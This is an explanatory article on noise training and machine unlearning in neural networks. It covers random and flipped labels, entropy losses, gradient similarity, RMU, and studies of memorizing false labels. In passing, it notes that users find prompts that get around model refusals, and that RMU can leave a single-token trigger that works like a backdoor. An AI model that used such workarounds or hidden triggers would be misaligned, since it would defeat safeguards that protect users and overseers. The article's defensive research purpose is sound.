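# What a network actually learns when trained to output noise on a task

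## The question and the three possible answers

Noise training is further training of a neural network on answers that carry no information about what is correct. Suppose a language model gets about 90% of yes/no science questions right. A developer flips a coin for each of a thousand such questions and trains the model to give the answer the coin shows. The developer flips again on every pass, so there is no fixed set of answers to learn. After enough passes, the model scores 50% on those questions, the same as guessing. What has the model learned from this training?

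The network may have lost the ability to answer science questions. It may have changed only its responses to the thousand questions it was trained on. Or it may have learned a general habit of answering at random, which would also affect questions about history or grammar. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024) tested nearly the same procedure on 21 language tasks, and the results varied widely across tasks.

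### How a network arrives at an answer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, using many adjustable numbers called weights. For a language model, the input is text, and the output is a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A logit can be any real number, so a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how to use this for classification by including the question in the text and checking which candidate answer is more probable as the next token.

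If we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities of two candidates depend only on the gap between their logits. If "yes" has a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of 0, "yes" has a probability of 0.88 and "no" 0.12. If the gap is zero, each has a probability of 0.5.

An example's label is the answer that the training data give for it. Training compares the model's probabilities with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. In the example just given, the loss is 0.13 if the label is "yes" and 2.13 if it is "no". The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This calculation does not depend on whether the label is true. When a coin flip produces a label that contradicts a confident model, the loss is large and the update moves the model strongly toward the other answer. Over repeated flips,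 the updates balance only when the model gives each option a probability of one half.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data chosen for some purpose, and noise training is fine-tuning with worthless labels. The model in the opening example learned most of its science in pretraining, before the developer fine-tuned it on the thousand questions.

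Each layer between the input and the output produces a list of numbers called hidden activations, which are the network's intermediate results. They can contain information that has no effect on the final answer. To look for this information, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, and test whether it can predict, say, the correct answer.

Held-out test examples are ones the developer doesn't train on, so they can show whether a change in behaviour carries over to new cases. Jurafsky and Martin warn that test questions often leak into training data and inflate a model's score. In noise training, a test question that leaks into the coin-flip questions lowers the score instead, which makes the forgetting look broader than it is. Zhang and colleagues found overlaps between training and test sets in some of their datasets and left the repeated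 questions out of the evaluation.

### Why anyone would train on noise

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge, skill or trace of data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and lists privacy, copyright and the risk of malicious use as the main motives. European law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a model can memorize personal details from its training text. Small devices can need unlearning too. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smart camera that recognizes staff by their faces and has to forget those who leave.

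*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes how the aim of unlearning expanded from deleting private data to safety, which means removing knowledge that helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but refusal leaves it in place, and users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. If the knowledge were absent from the weights, those prompts could not retrieve it.

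The cleanest way to remove the effect of unwanted data is to delete the data and train again from scratch. For a large model this is far too expensive, as Qiu and colleagues note, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the same point about filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data. So developers look for shortcuts that start from the model they already have. They pick a forget set, the examples whose effect they want to remove, and a retain set, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. They judge the result against the retrained model, the one they would have got by training from scratch without the forget set.

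Random labels are one of the simplest shortcuts. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that the noise should make the model imitate one that never had the forget set, since such a model would presumably not know the answers. But a model trained without the developer's thousand science questions would still have the rest of its pretraining text, and would probably answer most of them correctly anyway. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that a retrained model may well give partly correct answers about the deleted material, so a lower score is not always better. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, and use other names, such as suppression or editing, for the rest. Most researchers use the word for both, as does the definition above.

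Someone who wants a person's records deleted can say exactly which records they are, but a developer who wants a skill removed, as in the opening example, can only supply a sample of it. The model's knowledge of science did not come from the thousand questions, so the developer has to hope that the effect of the noise will spread from those questions to the whole skill and no further.

### The three accounts defined

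The answer gap for a question is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Before noise training, the gap is positive for about 90% of science questions. After noise training, the gap on the training questions is either close to zero or random in sign, so it no longer reflects the truth. The accounts disagree about how far this effect spreads to other questions.

**Memorization** means that the network changes its responses to the individual training examples, but the change does not carry over to new ones. It keeps its old way of answering science questions and adds a thousand exceptions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks have the capacity for this by training image classifiers to fit entirely random labels without error.

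**Task-specific forgetting** is the loss of the target skill on new examples of that task, with other tasks unaffected. The answer gap collapses on science questions in general and stays the same on everything else. The developer wants this result. The definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the knowledge is gone or the network has merely stopped using it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, separates these possibilities into levels. At the lowest level, behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. At the middle level, the forgotten data have less influence on the internal representations. At the highest level, true forgetting, the model behaves like the retrained model.

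A **randomizing rule** is a learned tendency to give uninformative answers that applies beyond the task used in training. This account is less obvious than the other two, but it is worth taking seriously because the developer's questions share more than their subject, science. They all offer two options and call for a one-word answer, and they probably share a layout. A change in the weights that responds to any of these features can lower the loss just as well as one that responds to the science, and it will carry over to a history question with the same layout. This effect is called spillover, a change in performance on tasks that were not in the forget set.

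The table sets out what each account predicts for the opening example.

| Where to look | Task-specific forgetting | Memorization | Randomizing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| New examples of the same task | Chance | About as good as before | Chance |
| Other tasks | About as good as before | About as good as before | Worse, perhaps down to chance, and most of all where the questions look alike |
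| Internal activations | A linear probe fails on science questions if the knowledge is gone, and succeeds if the network has only stopped using it | A probe still finds the correct answers to new questions, and probably to the training questions too | A probe still finds the correct answers, in science and in the other affected tasks |
| Speed of relearning | Slow if the knowledge is gone; fast if the network has only stopped using it | New questions need no relearning; the training questions may need correcting one by one | Fast, and true answers in one affected task should help to restore the others |

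The entries on accuracy follow from the definitions. The entries on activations and relearning are only expectations, and someone could accept the same account but disagree with them. For example, a randomizing rule might operate in the early layers and disrupt the activations too, though a small change near the output seems easier for the training algorithm to find.

The measurements also have problems. Deeb and Roger point out that a linear probe can detect information in the activations but can miss information that is still in the weights. They cite models on which probes did badly, even though users could extract the supposedly removed knowledge with the right prompts. So a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A relearning test checks how much of a removed ability returns after a little further training. If the skill comes back in a hundred training steps, whether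 that is fast depends on how long a model without the skill would have needed, and that comparison is usually missing.

Poor results on other tasks are also ambiguous, because training on noise may have taught the network a rule or may just have damaged it. Xu and colleagues call forgetting "catastrophic" when performance collapses on the retained material as well as on the forget set, and such a collapse can happen without the network learning a rule to answer at random. Evidence for the rule would be a model that still writes normal text and handles tasks of a different form, but gives even odds whenever it has to choose between two options.

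Researchers also have some freedom in deciding what counts as another task. Yoon and colleagues raise the case of a developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs and must decide whether to block only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. If the model gets worse at chemistry, that is spillover under the narrow definition but success under the broad one. A claim of task-specific forgetting therefore means little unless the task's boundaries are defined.

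### Why 50% on the training examples is not enough

The table's entries for the training examples are all the same because every account starts from the fact that the developer trained the model until it scored 50% on those questions. The score confirms that the optimization worked, but evidence about what the model learned has to come from elsewhere.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the answer gap. Evaluators commonly count an answer as correct if the right option has even a slightly higher probability. A gap of 0.01 gives the right option a probability of 50.25%, so a model could spread its probabilities almost evenly and still score 100%. If the developer flipped the coins only once and reused the results, a model could instead memorize them and answer every training question very confidently but score about 50% against the truth. Evaluators need the probabilities to see how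 different these models are.

In practice, the result will probably be a mix of the three. For example, noise training might lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 50% on the training questions, from 90% to 70% on new science questions, and from 90% to 80% on other subjects. Of the 40 points lost on the training questions, 20 carry over to new science questions, and 10 of those also carry over to other subjects. So roughly half of the loss is memorization, a quarter is specific to science, and a quarter is general. This split is only rough because averages can hide variation between subjects. The 70% could reflect a slight loss in every science, or a complete loss in physics and none in biology.

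More than one mechanism can operate on a single example. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models that learned addition from data containing some wrong sums. For a training item such as 3012 + 2473, mislabeled 7143, the models first learned to predict the correct answer, 5485, and only later memorized the false one. The mechanism for adding correctly remained after they memorized the false answer. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports something similar for arithmetic data in which about 80% of the labels were noise. The networks could recover the true rule internally, but fitting the false labels kept it from showing in their answers.

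## The kinds of noise a network can be trained on, and what each rewards

The developer in the opening example flipped a new coin for every question on every pass. The developer could just as easily have flipped once per question and kept the results, or marked every wrong answer as the right one. Either choice could also have ruined the model's score on the training questions, but the output that minimizes the loss depends on the kind of noise. With some kinds, a model can reach the lowest loss only if it can still work out the right answer.

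### Five targets for one question

A question with four options shows the differences better than a yes/no question. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives options A to D the probabilities *p* = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Let *q* be the target probabilities that training aims for. An ordinary label sets *q* to 1 for the labelled option and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss is −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Its gradient with respect to the logits is *p* − *q*, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each logit. Training therefore lowers the logit of any option whose probability is above its target.

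The loss also equals H(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*). The first term is the entropy of the target, −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, which is 0 when the target is certain and ln 4 ≈ 1.386 when all four options are equally likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which is 0 when the prediction equals the target and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore always lowest when *p* = *q*, where it equals the entropy of the target.

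With fixed random labels, the developer draws one option per question and repeats it in every pass. If the draw is B, the loss on that question falls toward 0 as the model's probability for B approaches 1. A quarter of the questions get their correct answer by luck, and training on those reinforces what the model had already learned. To reach a loss of 0 on a thousand questions, the model has to distinguish each question from the rest, because only a question's identity predicts its label. If it can't, it minimizes its loss by spreading probability almost evenly across the options.

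With redrawn random labels, the target changes from pass to pass, and the average target is *u*, the uniform distribution with ¼ on each option. The first pass is the same as with fixed labels, so the two procedures differ only from the second pass on. A draw of A gives a gradient of (−0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), and a draw of B gives (0.85, −0.95, 0.05, 0.05). Averaged over the four possible draws, the gradient is *p* − *u* = (0.60, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20). The lowest average loss is ln 4, which memorizing cannot reduce. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers, with random relabelling as one of three classical baselines.

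A uniform target trains on ¼ for every option instead of drawing a label. Its gradient is exactly *p* − *u*, the same as the average gradient from redrawn labels, but without the jitter. The jitter may matter a little. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) mixed a small amount of noise into ordinary training, where it can improve a model by making it less overconfident. On a language modelling test, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 78.4 for the baseline, 77.7 with random labels, and 76.6 with label smoothing, which mixes the uniform target into the true labels. These results also show that a uniform target doesn't harm a model's knowledge when true labels accompany it.

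The last two targets depend on the correct answer. The first is an answer drawn at random from the incorrect options, as in one of Lin and colleagues' two methods. If the developer redraws it in every pass, the average target is 0 for A and ⅓ for each of the others, and the lowest loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The second is a flipped label, which replaces the correct answer with a particular wrong one. A yes/no task has only one wrong answer, so the two targets are the same there.

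| Target, when A is correct | Loss at the start | Gradient at the start | Best output | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random label (B drawn) | 3.00 | (0.85, −0.95, 0.05, 0.05) | All on B | 0 |
| Redrawn random labels, on average | 2.29 | (0.60, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20) | ¼ on each | 1.386 |
| Uniform target | 2.29 | (0.60, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20) | ¼ on each | 1.386 |
| Redrawn incorrect answers, on average | 3.00 | (0.85, −0.28, −0.28, −0.28) | 0 on A, ⅓ on each of the others | 1.099 |
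| Flipped label (A replaced by B) | 3.00 | (0.85, −0.95, 0.05, 0.05) | All on B | 0 |

### Noise that rewards knowing the answer

The rows for the fixed and the flipped label are identical because they describe a single question. Over a thousand questions, the two are very different because only flipped labels follow a simple rule, which is to work out the right answer and give a different one. A model that already knows science only has to learn the second step, and the rule also works on new questions.

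Incorrect-only labels have a similar effect, because a model must be able to identify the correct answer to avoid it. If the correct answers are spread evenly over A to D, a model without this ability does best by putting ¼ on each option, for a loss of 1.386. A model that identifies the correct answer and avoids it gets 1.099. The reward for keeping this ability is therefore about 0.29 per question, and it shrinks as the number of options grows. With 100 classes it is ln(100/99), or about 0.01, and incorrect-only labels are then almost the same as ordinary random ones.

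A score below chance is evidence of knowledge. A model that gets 90% of yes/no questions right can invert its answers to get 10%, and inverting them again restores the 90%. Zhang and colleagues, who also ran their experiment with flipped labels, accordingly took the lowest achievable accuracy to be 1 minus the accuracy after fine-tuning on correct answers. A model with no knowledge would score about 50%. On 1,000 questions, guessing rarely gives fewer than 450 correct answers, so bad luck would not explain a score of 400. A model that always answers "yes" could still get that score if 60% of the correct answers were "no", so the test needs equal numbers of "yes" and "no" correct answers.

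For the same reason, 50% accuracy is the wrong goal for a developer who trains on flipped labels. A model whose accuracy is falling from 90% to 10% passes through 50%, and stopping training there produces a score that looks like ignorance.

### Accuracy, entropy and the maximum-entropy loss

A model that has memorized random answers and a model that gives every option equal probability can both score at chance, but their predictions differ in entropy, H(*p*). On a four-option question, the entropy is close to 0 for the memorized answers and 1.386 for equal probabilities. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that only suppress the correct answer don't necessarily raise the entropy. The lost probability may move to one other token, such as a synonym, and leave the model just as confident as before.

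A developer can train for high entropy directly. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) writes out why this is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution:

KL(*p*‖*u*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ − Σ *p*ᵢ ln ¼ = ln 4 − H(*p*)

Since ln 4 is a constant, the divergence falls by exactly as much as the entropy rises. Redrawn labels minimize the reverse divergence, KL(*u*‖*p*). Both divergences are zero at the even spread, but their gradients differ. By Pereyra and colleagues' formula for the entropy gradient, the maximum-entropy loss has a gradient of *p*ᵢ(ln *p*ᵢ + H(*p*)) on each logit. In the worked question that is (0.36, −0.12, −0.12, −0.12), a weaker push in the same direction as *p* − *u*. If the model starts with 0.997 on A and 0.001 on each of the others, the push on A is only 0.02, compared with 0.75 from random labels. So the maximum-entropy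 loss barely moves a model that is almost certain, while random labels push such a model hardest. However, KL(*p*‖*u*) can never exceed ln 4, while KL(*u*‖*p*) grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the maximum-entropy loss for unlearning, together with ordinary training on a retain set. The loss applies to every token of the forget set's questions and answers, and it trains the model toward a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 10.4 nats, and a model that reached it would write gibberish. By contrast, a model trained on redrawn labels for four options would still answer with one of the four.

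Yuan and colleagues chose to imitate a randomly initialized network because they distrust the retrained model as a standard. In one benchmark, the stand-in for the retrained model never saw the facts about certain fictional authors. When asked about them, it confidently made up answers, and GPT-4o judged its answers to 74% of the questions to be hallucinations. A randomly initialized network has no knowledge and assigns equal probability to everything. That behavior is easy to specify, but it isn't how a language model normally behaves when it lacks a fact.

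The researchers also tried to make Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people. With the maximum-entropy loss, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with short factual questions, dropped only from 51% to 49%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the correct answers, cut TriviaQA accuracy to 7%, although accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU only fell from 64% to 59%. The researchers suspect that TriviaQA accuracy fell because the test's short questions and answers have the same format as the data the model was trained to forget. If so, the damage spread to other questions through their shared format, though it came from a different kind of training than random labels.

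Several variants from 2026 restrict the loss to fewer tokens. Zhai and colleagues take only the *K* tokens that the original model rates most probable at the start of a sensitive passage and push their logits toward a common value *c*, using the loss (1/*K*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *c*)². On a benchmark about fictional authors, their Llama 2 model kept a utility score of 0.62, compared with 0.63 before unlearning and 0.51 for a method that flattens the whole vocabulary. However, the right answer remains one of *K* candidates unless a low *c* moves much of the probability to other tokens. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, also use the most probable tokens to approximate the entropy, and they flatten the predictions only for the tokens that carry the fact, which in "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*" means "Carrie".

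*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) stops raising the entropy once it reaches a threshold. Its loss is max(0, τ ln *V* − H(*p*)), where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Above the threshold, the gradient is exactly zero, so tokens that the model has already forgotten don't disturb it further. Pereyra and colleagues tried nearly the same threshold in 2017 to improve classifiers. The threshold has a drawback when forgetting is measured by accuracy, because training can stop while the model still picks the correct answer. In the four-option question, a threshold of 80% of the maximum entropy is about 1.11, which the model reaches with a probability of 0.60 on A, the correct answer, and 0.13 on each of the others.

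### When the effect spreads to other questions

The five targets determine the best output on the training questions. They don't determine what happens to a new question, because the network can reach the same outputs through different changes to its weights. A first-order approximation helps here. For yes/no questions, let *s* be the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and *g* the answer gap defined earlier. One training step on the questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … changes the gap on another question *x*′ by about

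Δ*g*(*x*′) ≈ −η Σᵢ *k*(*x*′, *x*ᵢ) (*s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and *t*ᵢ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The difference *s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ is the output error, which averages *s*ᵢ − ½ for coin flips. The gradient similarity *k*(*x*′, *x*ᵢ) measures how much the two questions depend on the same weights. For each weight, we multiply the derivatives of the two questions' gaps with respect to that weight, and *k*(*x*′, *x*ᵢ) is the sum of these products.

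The formula follows from the training rule. Each question changes the weights by −η times its output error times its list of derivatives, and these changes move the gap on *x*′ according to that gap's derivatives. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the general version for any number of options, leaving out terms that are negligible when the step is small. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) extends the analysis to language models. A language model's answer is usually a sequence of tokens, which complicates the analysis, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that the basic version applies directly to the first token. The basic version is therefore enough for a yes/no answer, which needs only one token.

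Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the correct answer on each of a thousand training questions, so every output error averages 0.4. Let each question's similarity to itself be 1 and its similarity to any other science question be 0.001. In one step, a training question moves by 0.4 because of its own error and by about another 0.4 because of the 999 others (both times η). A new science question moves by 0.4, about half as far. If these similarities stay constant, then by the time the training questions reach even odds, the new question has lost half its gap. It still gives 0.75 to the correct answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall. With a similarity of 0.0001, it loses only an eleventh of its gap and gives 0.88. Noise training therefore stays local when each question's similarity to itself outweighs its summed similarity to all the others, but many weak similarities can add up and make it spread.

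A positive similarity means that a step that favours the correct answer on one question also favours it on the other. A shared layout is not enough to produce this. For example, if a weight makes "yes" more likely on every question with a certain layout, lowering it hurts the questions where "yes" is correct and helps those where "no" is correct, and the two effects cancel out in a balanced training set. But there might also be a shared mechanism that turns any information the network has into a one-word answer. Weakening that mechanism shrinks the gap on every question that relies on it, including those about history, which is one way a randomizing rule could arise.

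Correct labels enter the same formula, with an output error of *s*ᵢ − 1. Even so, on some of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that training on correct answers carried over to new questions, while training on random answers did not. This may be partly because correct labels have the most effect on questions the model gets wrong, while noise has the most effect on questions it answers confidently.

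The similarities also change during training, so the formula is only reliable for small steps. They stay almost constant in extremely wide networks trained with small learning rates, but not in language models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that when language models are fine-tuned, the similarities change mostly in strength and keep a stable direction, so their starting values can still serve as a guide.

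*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) works out an exact version of this for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, trained on redrawn labels. When the model has at least as many weights as examples, its output on a new input changes only through the part of that input that is a combination of the forget set's inputs. If the input has no such part, the output stays the same. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, long enough training instead drives every expected logit to zero, so the model ends up at even odds on everything. On an accuracy test, this would look like a learned rule to randomize, even though weight decay has only erased what the model had learned.

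Experiments on other unlearning methods support the link between similarity and spread. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared the gradients of forget and retain examples in two ordinary networks and found cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. Unlearning did much collateral damage in these networks, and less in networks trained for so long that the two sets of gradients had become nearly independent. That is a correlation, but *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the overlap deliberately by training six language models on Wikipedia, each with a different degree of separation between biology and everything else. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less on other subjects under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times less under a third.

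*PreUnlearn* (2026) measured the damage to language models at three distances from the forget set and found that the damage decreased with distance for every combination of model and algorithm. The choice of forget set also mattered. For one model under gradient ascent, the largest effect across 100 forget sets was 2.15 times the smallest.

### Noise inside the network

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) applies noise to the hidden activations instead of the output. Before training, the developer chooses a layer and draws a random direction *u*, a vector of length 1 (not the uniform distribution from before), and keeps it fixed throughout training. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the loss in two parts. On the forget set, the loss is ‖*a*′ − *c*·*u*‖², the squared distance between the new activations *a*′ and *u* scaled up by a large number *c*. On the retain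 set, it is ‖*a*′ − *a*‖², the squared distance between *a*′ and the original model's activations *a*.

The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper on a test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. One version of the paper used a meaningful direction instead of a random one. It subtracted the model's activations for "You are an expert" at some topic from those for "You are a novice" at it, then pushed the model in the resulting direction on hazardous text. This lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

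RMU has no target for the output, so it affects the answers indirectly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* shows that pushing the activations toward a random direction makes the model less confident in each token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the push ignores which features carry the unwanted knowledge, and proposes a selective version.

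The random direction is the same for every text in the forget set, so the network doesn't have to memorize a separate response to each one. But to satisfy both parts of the loss, it must still tell hazardous text from harmless text. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that the network can mistake a harmless question for a hazardous one if it contains a single token from the forget set. That token can disrupt the answer much like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain word appears.

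## Memorization: what networks learn from random and partly random labels

A network can reach zero loss on fixed random labels only by memorizing them, so researchers have long used such labels to study memorization. Most of their networks started from scratch and had no skill to lose, so these experiments can't show forgetting, but they do show what a network learns from the noise itself. Other experiments mixed a learnable rule with false labels to see whether a network loses the rule when it memorizes the false labels.

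### Pure noise

The best-known experiment comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. It used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a fixed random one. A small version of Inception, an image classifier, fit 100% of the random labels and scored 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also fit 100% of the training set but scored 85.75% on the test images.

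The researchers repeated this on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fit 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set, about the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), it still fit 91.18%.

Random labels took longer to learn than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The loss was slow to start falling but then fell quickly. Images made of random pixels were easier to fit than real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest this is because random images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. This agrees with the similarity formula in the previous section. Two photographs of frogs probably depend on many of the same weights, so an update that trains the network to label one a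 truck also changes its output for the other. By the same reasoning, a developer's coin flips should be harder to memorize when the questions are very similar.

The paper also proves that a surprisingly small network has enough capacity. For *n* examples of *d* numbers each, a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels at all. The proof uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

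1. Choose a direction in which the examples fall at *n* different points on a line, *x*₁ < *x*₂ < … < *x*ₙ.
2. Give the network *n* units with thresholds between these points, so that *b*₁ < *x*₁ < *b*₂ < *x*₂ and so on. The first example then activates only the first unit, the second example activates the first two, and each later example activates one more.
3. Set the output weights in order. The first example determines the first weight, the second example then determines the second weight, and so on to the last.

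The CIFAR-10 images had 28 × 28 pixels in three colours after cropping, so 102,352 weights would be enough to memorize labels for all 50,000 of them. The small Inception network had about 1.65 million. A language model with billions of weights therefore has far more capacity than it needs to memorize a thousand coin flips. The proof doesn't show that training would find this solution, or that a model would memorize if an easier way to lower the loss were available.

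Labels that look like noise can still contain information. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST after replacing every label with a random incorrect one. Accuracy on the test digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The networks had learned to recognize the digits well enough to avoid the right answer without ever seeing a correct label. By the calculation in the previous section, ruling out the true class lowers the loss by only ln(10/9), or about 0.1 per example. When the random labels could also be correct by chance, the networks' test predictions did not contain this information about the true class.

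### What random labels teach about the inputs

A network that scores at chance on new images may still have learned something from its training images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with the principal components of the data. Principal components are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary, ordered from most variation to least.

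The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and use their principal components as the coordinate axes. Now reverse the sign of the first coordinate in every input. The reversed dataset was exactly as likely as the original. Since the labels are random, they have no connection to the inputs that the reversal could break. If the initial weights favour no direction either, training on the reversed data is just as likely to produce the mirror image of any set of weights as training on the original data is to produce the weights themselves. Each weight vector *w* in the first layer is therefore as likely as its mirror image, which gives

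E[*w*₁*w*₂] = −E[*w*₁*w*₂] = 0

The same argument applies to every other pair of coordinates. The weights are therefore uncorrelated along the data's principal components, so these are also the principal components of the weights. The argument doesn't determine how much the weights vary along each one. In the experiments, the variation in the weights first rose and then fell as the variation in the data increased.

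Real photographs are not Gaussian, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Maennel and colleagues also found the alignment on CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels.

They then tested whether this learning is useful. They trained VGG16, another image classifier, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then gave it a new output layer and trained it on 25,000 fresh images. With one group of settings, the network learned the fresh images faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random.

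The advantage might simply have come from larger weights. Training with the cross-entropy loss tends to increase their size, which changes how fast the network learns afterwards. To rule this out, the researchers scaled each layer back to its original size before the second round of training, and the advantage remained. They did not rescale ResNet18, a third classifier, because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions, so its results are weaker evidence.

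In another test, on a simple network, the researchers replaced the learned filters (the small patterns of weights that the first layer applies to patches of the image) with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave almost the same advantage, although they could not store any particular image or label. The researchers also constructed starting weights for three layers directly from the images, without training on random labels. After 100 steps of training on true labels, a network with these weights reached 40% accuracy on test images, compared with 31% for a network with ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 56% and 53%.

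Training on random labels could also do harm. With a second group of settings, VGG16 learned the fresh images more slowly than a network trained from scratch. It had first learned 50 random classes instead of 5, but its initial weights and training length also differed, so the number of classes may not be the cause. As soon as the second round of training began, many ReLU units in its later layers started to output zero for every image. Such units receive no gradient, so they usually can't recover. Wider networks were affected less because they had more units to spare. Even with the favourable settings, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than for a network trained from scratch.

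The results on ImageNet were mixed. In one of two sets of experiments, only ResNet18, the network without the correction for weight size, learned faster after pretraining on random labels.

Fitting noise can teach a network the general structure of its inputs, mostly in the early layers, while the later layers specialize in the labels. A pretrained language model probably has little to gain from this, because it has already learned the structure of text. The loss of working units in the later layers may matter more, since it would make the network worse at many tasks at once. In an accuracy test, this could look like a randomizing rule. However, this mechanism depends on ReLU units, and most current language models use smoother functions.

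### When most of the answers are right

When labels are purely random, a network can only memorize them. *Reason to Rote* instead trained small language models on data that followed a rule with a few exceptions. The first task was the four-digit addition mentioned earlier, with 40,000 training sums, of which 2,000 had wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the true sum in every digit, so a model could not get any part of it by adding correctly.

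The model switched from the true answers to the wrong ones well into training. Its accuracy on the mislabelled sums, measured against the true answers, reached nearly 100% by step 4,000 (about 200 passes through the data) and began to fall only after about step 5,000. By the end, the model gave the wrong answers it had been trained on for almost all of these sums, but it still added new numbers almost perfectly.

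The second task used fictional people and relationships. The model learned facts such as "Adam is mentored by Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a wrong answer. The order was the same, although the model never reached 100% on the true answers to the mislabelled questions.

The researchers then looked for the true answers inside the models that had memorized the wrong ones. For addition, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to see which token they make most likely. A linear probe could have misled them, because it can learn to do part of the addition from the leading digits. The logit lens needs no training, so it can only reveal what the activations already contain.

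At layer 2, one layer before the last, the logit lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right only about 22% of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens gave the correct digit for about 0% of these sums and the memorized digit for about 100%. The model therefore computed at least part of the correct answer before replacing it with the memorized one.

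For the two-hop questions, a linear probe at layer 5 found the true answer to more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. When the addition model was given the correct first digit of a memorized sum, it completed the rest of the true sum almost perfectly.

### How the network stores the wrong answers

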